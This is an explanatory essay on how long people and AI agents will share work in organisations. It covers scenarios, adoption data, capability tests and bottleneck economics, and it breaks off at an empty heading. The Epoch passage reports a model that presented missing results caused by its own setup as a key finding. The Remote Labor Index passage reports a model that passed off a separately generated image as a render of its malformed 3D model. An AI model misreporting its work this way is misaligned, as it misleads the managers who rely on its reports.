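# How long humans and AI agents will share work in organisations

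## What sharing work with AI agents means, and five ways it could go

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a database, a web browser or an email account, without a person directing each step. In the mid-2020s organisations began giving agents work that only employees had done before, and some now split a single job between the two. Mixed work is work that an organisation divides between employees and AI agents.

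Nobody knows how long mixed work will last, and informed people disagree by decades. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects it to be short in software engineering. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, with people in control of it throughout. The disagreement is partly about what AI will be able to do, and much of the rest is about cost, law, trust and what customers want. An organisation could keep people long after agents are able to do their jobs, or replace them before the agents are ready.

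### Agents and tools

A clerk who chases unpaid invoices with a chat assistant opens the ledger, picks an overdue invoice, asks for a polite reminder, corrects the draft and sends it, then starts again with the next one. The assistant answers each request, and the clerk decides what to do next. With an agent, the clerk asks once for everything more than thirty days overdue to be collected, with no discounts. The agent looks up the invoices, writes to the customers, reads their replies, checks the bank account and works out whom to chase again. It tells the clerk only when a customer disputes a bill. The clerk no longer checks each reminder before it goes out, so finds out about one sent to the wrong company only afterwards.

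In practice, the distinction is blurry. The same underlying model can run both products, and plenty of software sold as an agent still stops for approval every few steps. In a 2026 exercise on the future of agents, the consultancy Deloitte describes an agent as partly a tool, partly an asset that needs supervision, and sometimes more like a colleague than a platform. That is too loose to be a definition, but it shows why companies can't agree on whether to manage agents as staff or as software.

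### Three tests of lasting

An arrangement can last in one sense and end in another, so it helps to ask separately whether people still have the jobs, whether the jobs pay enough to live on, and whether people's decisions still change what the organisation does.

A hypothetical insurer employs 200 claims adjusters, who read claims and decide what to pay. Ten years later, it still employs all 200 at the same real salary because a regulator requires a human signature on every decision. But an agent now reads the claims and drafts the decisions, and adjusters have forty seconds to approve each one, with a bonus for speed. The insurer passes the jobs and pay tests but fails the decisions test, because claimants would receive the same money if every draft were approved automatically.

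That thought experiment is the way to apply the decisions test in general. The test is whether the adjuster would have stopped a bad decision. Counting how often people overrule the agent doesn't show this, since an adjuster who never overrules it may be agreeing with good decisions. Deloitte advises managers to watch for approval speed becoming the main measure of performance, because reviewers can then start approving decisions without checking them.

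The same insurer could fail in the opposite way. Suppose it dismisses 195 adjusters and keeps five, who write the rules on which claims to pay and investigate the odd cases. Those five have more influence over outcomes than the 200 ever had. Whether the other 195 find work depends on the rest of the economy, so the jobs test can have different results for a firm and a country.

In a policy paper on AI and work, Anthropic cites economists' scenarios that range from modest growth to a world where output doubles but wages collapse. In that world, people might still have jobs and make decisions that count, but not earn enough to live on.

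### Two forecasts from 1960

The idea that people and computers would share work, and the doubt about how long, both go back to the first generation of commercial computers. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a close partnership in which people would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers did the routine work in between. He hoped to hand over the preparation that took up about 85% of his "thinking" time, according to a log he kept of his working days in 1957: finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form.

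Licklider did not expect the partnership to be permanent. He called it "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and was willing to concede that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future. A study group working on Air Force research had guessed that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. On that basis, he allowed five years to build the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500", a range that covers nearly every position taken today.

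Licklider also described a less attractive kind of sharing. Some systems of his day were meant to be fully automatic but fell short, so their operators did whatever had proved infeasible to automate. These operators were "there more to help than to be helped", and he would not call that a partnership. Such a workplace passes the jobs test, but it passes the decisions test only if the leftover work happens to include some real choices.

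Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, looked ahead to 1985 in his essay *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?* (1960). According to *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002), he expected comparative advantage to determine how people and machines would divide the work. A worker or machine has a comparative advantage in a task when assigning it the task means losing less output elsewhere than assigning the task to another would. Someone who is better than a colleague at both managing and typing may still do best to leave the typing to the colleague, if the gap in managing is larger. Simon thought people would keep their greatest advantage in flexible, general-purpose problem solving, in using their senses and hands, and in having legs that could carry these abilities over rough ground.

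The argument is reassuring about jobs. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage*, which summarises a 1965 version of it, makes the strong claim that people and machines can both be fully employed whatever their relative productivity. But a rule for dividing tasks doesn't determine what each task pays, so the pay test remains undecided even if Simon was right.

In 2002, Langlois thought Simon's predictions had held up remarkably well. He added his own reason to expect that to continue, which was that building narrow machines would still make economic sense whatever the limits of AI turned out to be. Agents challenge that reasoning because their developers now sell general-purpose problem solving, the first item on Simon's list of human advantages.

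### How far use has gone

In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees told the polling company Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). Frequent users reported spending less time on searching and writing, but most reported no change in mental effort or in how much they collaborated. Individual use rose slightly from the second quarter, when the figures were 52% and 15% (Kemp, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*). Adoption by employers grew faster in that second quarter, with the share of employees who said their organisation had integrated AI tools rising from 41% to 47%.

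Counting workplaces gives a lower number. A quarter of US establishments use AI, and 28.2% expect to be using it within six months, according to Census Bureau survey data cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier. Gallup's 53% is higher than the Census Bureau's 25% mostly because Gallup counts people, including those who open a chatbot twice a year, while the Census Bureau counts establishments. A three-person bakery and a bank's head office each count as one establishment, and large establishments are much more likely to use AI than small ones.

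Hours may be the better measure of how much work has moved to AI. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports estimates from the GenAI Adoption Tracker, which draws on a national survey of adults aged 18 to 64. In May 2026, 45.2% of employed respondents used generative AI for their jobs, but it accounted for only 6.3% of all working hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of them. The savings are also uneven. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a survey of 38,375 adults, found that the 9% of workers who save eight hours a week or more account for over half of all the hours saved, while 55% of workers do not use AI regularly.

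None of these figures separates agents from chat assistants, so we can learn little from them about mixed work in the strict sense. The evidence on agents is mainly plans and forecasts. Nearly three-quarters of the organisations in a Deloitte survey plan to use agents at least moderately within two years, and the research company Gartner forecasts that the average Fortune 500 company will have 150,000 of them by 2028. Such evidence is weak, particularly when it comes from firms that advise companies on buying technology.

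Effects on employment are visible but small so far. Lichtenberg reports that economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. That count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman also modelled the net effect and estimated a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. Announced cuts also vary widely from month to month. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 AI-attributed cuts in May 2026 and 1,265 in October.

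### Five scenarios

People who write scenarios usually cross two uncertainties, and which two they choose limits what the scenarios can show. Deloitte built four futures for 2030 by asking whether companies will treat agents as labour or as infrastructure, and whether the gains will spread widely or go to a few. The World Economic Forum's 2026 scenarios for jobs crossed the pace of AI progress with the readiness of the workforce. Both choices are sensible for an executive planning a budget. But neither of Deloitte's axes is about whether people stay, and in all four of its futures people and agents still work in the same companies. To examine how long mixed work lasts, it is more useful to vary who does the work in about ten years and what keeps them there. Five answers seem worth separating.

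The first possibility is a lasting division of work, in which people and agents work inside the same organisations for decades. An engineering consultancy in 2036, for example, would still have most of its staff. The engineers would talk to clients, choose which designs to pursue and brief the agents, which would run the calculations and write up the results. Few of the engineers would spend their days as they did in 2026. For this to happen, most jobs must keep some tasks that agents do badly or expensively, those tasks must be worth paying a person for, and new ones must appear as old ones disappear.

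Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case for it in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate inventing AI methods from building products, and both from adoption, which moves only as fast as people and institutions can change their habits. They cite electric motors as a precedent. Factories took decades to gain much from them because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work to suit the new source of power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing part of human work to consist of controlling AI by specifying what it should do, monitoring it, and stepping in.

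Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reaches a compatible view from data to date. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises the argument he published in July 2026. US unemployment stood at 4.2% in June. It had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, than among other workers. No occupation in O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of jobs and their tasks, had all of its tasks handled by Claude. That last finding is striking because McCrory also found that quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025, as reported in *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (Peregian Digital Hub, 2026).

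McCrory attributes this to AI's "stubbornly jagged" abilities. It can be strong on one task and weak on a similar one, so somebody has to direct it and catch its errors. In remarks quoted by Peregian Digital Hub, he says that people who know more about the field succeed more often and recover better when Claude makes a mistake, and that users become more successful after six months of practice. If AI were good enough alone, he argues, it should hardly matter who was using it.

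This is good evidence that people still add something, but weaker evidence about how long they will keep doing so. McCrory's unemployment forecast covers one year, and he accepts that hiring of young workers has weakened in the occupations most exposed to AI. He also accepts that change could come much faster if AI automated innovation itself, although a few essential tasks that are hard to automate might still slow it down.

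Amodei is the most prominent proponent of the opposite view, that mixed work is a passing phase before agents do the work alone. Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'* summarises his remarks on a podcast. A centaur here is a person and an AI that together outperform either alone. Amodei took the precedent from chess, where such pairs once beat the best programs but no longer do. He said the phase in software engineering may be "very brief", and that disruption of entry-level office work was a matter of a few years.

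In this scenario, AI agents run the consultancy's projects in 2036. The firm has owners and perhaps a few people who meet clients. It may even be an agent-only firm, a business in which AI agents do all the work and make all the day-to-day decisions. For this to happen, the agents must be good at the main task and able to check each other's work well enough that a human reviewer would add more delay than value. The law must also allow them to proceed without human review.

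Lichtenberg traces how Amodei's position has shifted. In May 2025 he said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. In a January 2026 essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". He still expected it to displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years, because the technology takes time to spread, as Fortune (2026) noted. In May 2026 he came much closer to McCrory's view, saying that when 90% of a job is automated, people spend all their time on the remaining 10% and get perhaps ten times as much done. This is a version of the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource cheaper to use increases its total use. A month later he again warned that large and enduring job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

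The May remark is an argument for a lasting division of work, at least while humans still do the last 10%. Lichtenberg raises the difficulty that markets and workers need time to adjust in this way, and Amodei himself says AI is moving faster than any earlier technology of its kind.

Sharing work with AI agents could be temporary and still last a long time. Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work at the Brookings Institution, predicts a "messy middle", a long and hard transition for the labour market, according to Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*. A transition of fifteen years would last until about retirement for someone who is fifty now, so for them it would differ little from a permanent arrangement.

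Mixed work might also end without people losing their place in the economy. In the separate-firms scenario, firms staffed by people trade with firms run by agents. A twelve-person law practice in 2036 might buy overnight document review from an agent-only firm and sell advice to clients who want to talk to a lawyer. For this to happen, mixing people and agents in one firm must cost more than it brings in, and the human firms must still have something to sell. Deloitte gives one reason why mixing could be costly. If agents have to communicate in ways that colleagues can follow, companies may end up limiting them to work that people can monitor. Support for the scenario as a whole comes more from economic theory than from forecasters, since human and AI firms can coexist in at least one formal model.

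Agents may become able to do nearly everything, while people stay because rules require them or because someone prefers to have them. In this scenario, the hospital of 2036 has a doctor sign each diagnosis because the law requires it. The school has teachers because parents insist, and the warehouse has staff because a union contract runs until 2040. These protections last only if they survive competition from places without them and customers keep paying the extra cost. Employers may also prefer to keep people. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) mentions sceptics who think bosses do so for reasons that have little to do with output. Others point to responsibility, such as the financial services executive who told Deloitte, "The machine will never be accountable." The insurer with 200 signing adjusters also belongs to this scenario, because a rule can protect a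 job even when the job no longer involves the judgement it used to.

The remaining scenario is retreat, in which organisations withdraw agents after failures, lawsuits or restrictions. The consultancy of 2036 still has software that answers questions and drafts text, but nothing that acts unsupervised. For a retreat to last, the harm must be something companies can neither prevent cheaply nor insure against, and competitors must pull back too, or the cautious firms will lose business to them. Nearly 70% of respondents to a Deloitte survey named an inability to trust and govern agents as a major barrier to getting value from them, but Deloitte also finds that most organisations plan to use agents more. None of the forecasters named here predicts a general retreat. A retreat confined to one industry or country is easier to imagine.

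The scenarios differ in which of the three tests they pass, and only some of the answers follow from the scenario itself.

| Scenario | Do people have the jobs? | Do the jobs pay? | Do people's decisions change outcomes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lasting division of work | Yes, with different tasks | Depends on how scarce the remaining human skills are | Yes, if people can set goals and reject results |
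| Passing phase | Very few | For those few, perhaps | Only through ownership and law |
| Separate firms | Yes, in the firms staffed by people | Depends on what those firms can still sell | Inside those firms |
| People kept by rule or preference | Yes | While the rule or the preference holds | Not necessarily |
| Retreat | Yes | Roughly as before agents | Yes |

Different industries could follow different paths, and one industry could pass through several. Programming might go the way Amodei expects, while hospitals keep their doctors because the law requires it.

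### When agents might be able to do the rest

Several of these scenarios depend on how soon agents could do the tasks that people still do. The boldest public forecasts are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Hassabis expects it within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* (Free Press Journal, 2026). His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower bar, "Minimal AGI", which is roughly a system that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can. In November 2026 Legg put the chance of that before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, 2026).

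Both men run or helped to found a company that builds these systems, which is a reason to discount their views, though the recent record suggests only modestly. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Members of the public and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate prediction, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September.

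That result doesn't apply directly to employment. A forecast about AGI concerns what a system can do, but an employer also has to want the system, afford it and be allowed to use it. Forecasts about jobs have a different record so far. The wave of AI layoffs that some expected for 2026 did not come. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs regards it as delayed and expects another year of little hiring and little firing first.

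## What agents still cannot do, and why the last tasks matter

A capability gap is the difference between what a job requires and what agents can do reliably. Benchmarks, the standardised tests that AI companies report when they release a model, are a poor guide to the size of this gap. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the newest Claude model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, or rewrite it so that a computer can check every step. Eight days after that announcement, the research group Epoch AI published a test of the same model on work from its own office. The model did none of the tasks to the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

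### Grading agents as if they were staff

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives some reasons why benchmark scores run ahead of economic effects. People who design benchmarks often pitch them at what the previous models could not do, rather than at what a person can do. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and AI companies sometimes train models to do well on the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* sets out the alternative of picking tasks that people do regularly, testing AI on them, and repeating the tests as models improve. The researcher Anson Ho tried this first on his own job. AI failed all of his tasks, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

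A larger version followed in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Epoch graded the results against a rubric listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

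Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. The requirements the models met may also have been the easy ones, so the score doesn't mean they are two-thirds of the way to automation. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models can do. In another, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's graphics to follow, while Epoch's designer made a clean and simple one.

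The experiment is the more worrying of the two failures because a manager who read only the write-up would have been misled, while anyone can see that a chart is cluttered.

Epoch repeated the test with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points between reports less than a month apart, while OpenAI's newer model did no better than its older one. Two Claude models met the lower standard Epoch would apply to a contractor when analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for a first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem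 if agents are to check each other's work soon.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. An employer choosing between them by this score would have missed a large difference. The index also did not show an earlier difference, when GPT-6 Astra ranked first but trailed Fable 5.1 on programming, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

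Epoch is one small organisation with demanding editors, but tests elsewhere found similar failures. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a mid-2026 test of office work in which the best model fully solved only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of trials with teams of scientists, in which the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. As errors become harder to spot, checking takes longer and can itself become a bottleneck.

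### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to test agents on work that clients had commissioned. It contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. Human evaluators compare each agent's result with the one a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

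The best agent scored 2.5% on the index when it came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, with Claude Opus 5.5 at about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8% (Hinchcliffe, *The Looming Labor Cliff*, 2026).

Part of the rise up to July came from a better setup. Agents now get up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent acts as a demanding client and sends work back for revision. The testers also allowed Fable 5 a budget of $150 a project, compared with $50 for the other models. An employer could buy the same improvements, so they count as real progress, though in the setup rather than the model.

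A model that satisfies the evaluators on two in five freelance projects still fails all of Epoch's tasks. This is probably because a freelance project comes with a written brief and the necessary files, so the client has already decided what is wanted. Several of Epoch's tasks consist largely of making that decision. If this explanation is right, agents should replace outside contractors sooner than staff. The one task on which Claude models reached Epoch's contractor standard fits this, but the explanation is still a guess based on two small sets of tasks.

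The index also shows how easily AI grading can overestimate agents. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one of those projects, the client wanted a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed model and made an attractive picture separately with an image generator. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at it, but operating professional software is one of the things agents do worst.

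### Research and code inside AI companies

AI companies have the strongest models, staff who know how to use them, and good reason to automate their own work. If people are still needed there, slow adoption can't fully explain why organisations still need humans.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, without help, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the 46% excludes tasks they didn't think worth trying. This selection could also hide progress, because people hand over harder tasks as their expectations rise.

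AI generates 75% of new code at Google, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The two figures cover different parts of the company and count different things. The 88% is more useful for judging whether people are still needed, because someone who tells an agent what to build, rejects its first version and explains why has contributed to the change without typing any of it.

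### Long tasks and small error rates

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In early 2025 METR put the best model's horizon on software tasks at about an hour and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In February 2026 it put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a margin of error from 6 to 98 hours because METR had too few tasks long enough for the model to fail. Several newer versions of Opus have been released since.

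A success rate of 50% is far below what most employers would accept. Suppose a job has 20 steps, an agent gets each step right 97% of the time, and one uncorrected error spoils the result. If errors are independent, the agent will finish the whole job correctly about 54% of the time (0.97^20). At 99% per step, this rises to about 82%. To get the whole job right 99% of the time, the agent must average no more than about one error in 2,000 steps.

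If errors occur at a constant rate over time, a model with a 14.5-hour horizon is 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 13 minutes. An agent could therefore look superhuman in a demonstration and still need a person available to help all day.

Two of the assumptions are doubtful. Agents catch some of their own mistakes, and an agent that makes an error on 3% of steps but repairs half of its errors would finish about 74% of the jobs. Errors also tend to cluster. An agent that misreads the brief may get every later step wrong, but make no errors on another job. At the same average error rate, clustering means that more jobs succeed and the failures are worse.

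In the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer. This is a stronger reason to doubt that failures come mainly from slips that add up, because such slips should make agents fail more often on longer projects. Agents could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of 14.5 hours in software, completed only 4.17% of the freelance projects.

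Agents have at least two kinds of capability gap. In work that is a long chain of similar steps, such as programming, they mostly need a lower error rate, and each improvement lets them do more work alone. Elsewhere they lack a particular skill, such as hearing the notes in a recording or using a design program properly. The second kind of gap may hardly change for years and then close with one new model.

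### When agents do 90% of a job

An analyst might need 40 hours to produce a market report. Collecting data, calculating and drafting take 36 of them. In the other four, the analyst works out what the client needs to know and decides what to recommend. If agents did the 36 hours of work instantly, the analyst could finish ten reports in the time one used to take.

If agents do 90% of a job, output per worker can rise at most tenfold, however fast the agents become. In general, if agents do a share *a* of the work in no time, output per worker rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*), which is 2 when agents do half the job and 20 when they do 95%. Time spent correcting the agents lowers the gain.

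AI can speed up individual tasks much more than it speeds up the work as a whole. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. By the formula, a company would get a factor of 1.9 if AI removed 47% of the working time and left the rest unchanged.

Whether the analysts keep their jobs depends on how many more reports clients will buy. A firm with ten analysts still needs all ten if it can sell ten times as many reports, but only two if it can sell twice as many. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If wages are the firm's only cost and it passes on the whole saving, the price falls by nine-tenths. With an elasticity of 1, sales then rise tenfold and employment stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales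 roughly triple and about two-thirds of the jobs disappear. If the agents cost money or the owners keep part of the saving, the price falls less and sales rise less.

Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that people would spend all their time on the remaining 10% of the work. That explains why each person would get more done, but whether anyone wants ten times as much depends on the kind of work. If software became cheaper, companies might order programs they would never have paid for before, whereas the demand for debt collection is limited by the number of unpaid invoices.

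### Two models of bottlenecks

A bottleneck task limits the output of a whole job or firm if someone does it badly or slowly. In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb model a job made of such tasks. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The quality of an O-ring job is the product of the qualities of its tasks, so doing one task very badly ruins the result even if the others are perfect.

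Gans and Goldfarb add that a worker's time is fixed, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the remaining tasks and do them better. In a hypothetical example, a worker divides the day equally between three tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it. If each quality is 1, output is their product, 1 × 1 × 1 = 1.

If a machine takes the first task, the worker can spend half the day on each of the other two instead of a third, and their quality rises from 1 to 1.5. Output is then 2.25 times the machine's quality, so the firm gains even if the machine is only 45% as good as the worker was. If a machine also takes the second task, the worker can spend the whole day on the third, and its quality rises to 3. This raises output only if the machine is more than 75% as good as the worker was at the start. To take over the last task without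 lowering output, a machine would need a quality of 3, three times what the worker achieved before any automation.

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the last task is by far the hardest to automate, and the worker who does it becomes more valuable. They conclude that workers' income can rise while automation is partial, and that the usual indices of exposure to AI, which add up the tasks in a job that AI could do, overstate how many people will lose work. Their argument is one of the few relevant to both the pay test and the jobs test.

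The example depends heavily on people doing better work when they have more time. That is plausible for the analyst's recommendations, but less so for a clerk who approves payments, since spending all day on a payment would not make the approval three times as good. If extra time adds nothing, the machine only has to match the worker's original quality. The example also leaves out wages. A firm might accept a somewhat worse machine for the last task, because it can stop paying the worker altogether only once that task is automated.

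Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply a similar idea to the whole economy and call the bottlenecks weak links. In their model, tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so having plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. As machines improve, the goods and services they produce become cheap, and output depends more and more on the tasks that people still do. They fitted the model to the history of automation in the United States and projected that growth will speed up slowly. Projected output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060.

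The projection is a useful corrective to the idea that automating most tasks must transform the economy at once. It is weaker as a forecast, because it assumes a pace based on decades in which machines took over tasks gradually. If agents take over tasks much faster than past machines did, weak links will still hold back output, but there will be fewer of them each year.

### How quickly the gaps are closing

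One objection is that agents will eventually do the remaining 10% too. Bottleneck tasks protect employment only while agents can't do them, and agents may master the last one suddenly. Gans and Goldfarb's own model partly supports this objection. Automating one task changes the value of automating the others, so a firm may automate nothing for a long time and then automate several tasks together, even if the machines improve steadily.

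Employment could fall most abruptly where the bottleneck argument looked most reassuring. Suppose agents do 90% of the work on each report, and analysts only choose the recommendations. A firm with ten analysts still needs all of them if its clients now want ten times as many reports. If agents then learn to choose the recommendations too, all ten jobs are at risk at once. A firm where demand grew less would have lost most of its analysts earlier and more gradually. Stable employment at 90% automation is therefore weak evidence that employment will be stable at 100%.

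The available measurements favour the reply, at least for work done on a computer.

| Measure | Earlier result | Latest result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote Labor Index, best automation rate | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| OpenAI, two-to-four-hour research tasks completed unaided | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| Epoch, best average score on its rubric | 65% (October 2026) | about 82% (November 2026) |
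| Epoch, tasks done to the employee standard | None (October 2026) | None (November 2026) |

The last two rows come from the same tests. Scores can rise a long way before any task becomes safe to hand over, and then several may become safe within a short time. A manager who counted only finished tasks would have seen no progress in the autumn of 2026.

A rough projection can use the odds of success, since a percentage can't keep doubling once it nears 100. On the Remote Labor Index, those odds rose about 27-fold in a year. If they kept rising at that rate, the best agent would reach 90% around late summer 2027 and 99% in mid-2028. The same calculation for OpenAI's research tasks gives 90% in early 2028 and 99% in mid-2029.

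These dates deserve little confidence. Each rests on two measurements, and OpenAI's researchers may have changed what they hand over to agents. The projects that agents still fail may also be harder in ways that earlier progress did not address. For example, Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, leading models went from struggling to beat the strategy video game Slay the Spire at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, the two best models win 17% and 20% of games, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

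Jobs also include work that neither Epoch's test nor the Remote Labor Index covers, such as calming an angry client, noticing that a colleague has misunderstood the plan, or going to look at a building. Agents are further behind at physical work, though they are improving there too. Hinchcliffe reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% at controlling two robot arms in a simulation, against 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra, but warns that skill in a simulator is a long way from a fleet of working robots.

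Even so, capability gaps alone would keep humans doing most computer-based jobs until 2036 only if the latest of these dates, mid-2029, were more than six years too early. That could happen, but the measurements don't point to it. The bottleneck argument is much stronger for the next two or three years, because agents that fail every one of Epoch's tasks can't replace Epoch's staff. This argument doesn't require assuming that progress will stop.

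The one task that an agent can already do well enough suggests that handing work over can be undramatic. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch now partly automates that step, and its designers still make the charts that require more thought.

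## When it still pays a firm to employ people

Even if agents become better than the staff at every task in an office, a firm might still employ people, because an agent can be better at a task and still cost more than a person.

An agent's price is mostly its compute cost, what a firm spends to run it, mainly on chips and electricity. Hiring a person for a task saves money when, per unit of output, the person's wage is lower than the agent's compute cost.

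An agent that processes 20 invoices an hour for $4 of compute does each one for $0.20. A person who processes one invoice an hour is therefore worth at most $0.20 an hour to the firm, because at any higher wage it would be cheaper to run the agent for another three minutes. If compute is so scarce that the same agent costs $400 an hour, each invoice costs $20, and the firm can pay the person up to $20 an hour even though they work no faster. The agent's time is then too valuable to spend on invoices that a person will process for less, perhaps because drug companies will pay $400 an hour for the same chips.

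This is the comparative advantage that Herbert Simon relied on in 1960, with prices added. The most a firm can pay a person per hour is the agent's hourly cost divided by the number of times faster the agent is, so people should move to the tasks where agents have the smallest lead. If an agent costs $4 an hour and is 20 times as fast as a person with invoices but only four times as fast at settling disputes with customers, the firm can pay a person at most $0.20 an hour for invoices and $1 for disputes. To be worth $20 an hour, a person would have to produce five times as much as the agent.

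If an employee on $30 an hour spends two minutes checking each invoice the agent processes, the checking adds $1 and brings the agent's cost to $1.20 an invoice. The cap on the other person's pay then rises to $1.20. But the firm also has to pay for that person's desk, manager and payroll taxes. If these come to more than $1.20 an hour, the agent would be cheaper even if the person worked for free.

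Leaving such overheads aside, there is always some wage at which hiring a person pays, but it may be too low to live on. People also have a lowest wage they will accept, which economists call the reservation wage. It depends on their savings, their benefits and what else they could do with the time. If the cap is below the reservation wage or the legal minimum, the job disappears. The old claim that people and machines can both be fully employed, whatever their relative productivity, therefore holds only if people will work for whatever wage the cap allows.

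The $400 case is the hopeful one, but it may not last. At that price, chip makers have a strong incentive to make more chips, and each new data centre makes compute a little less scarce. Wages then depend on whether valuable work for agents grows faster than the supply of chips to run them.

### Wages as machines multiply

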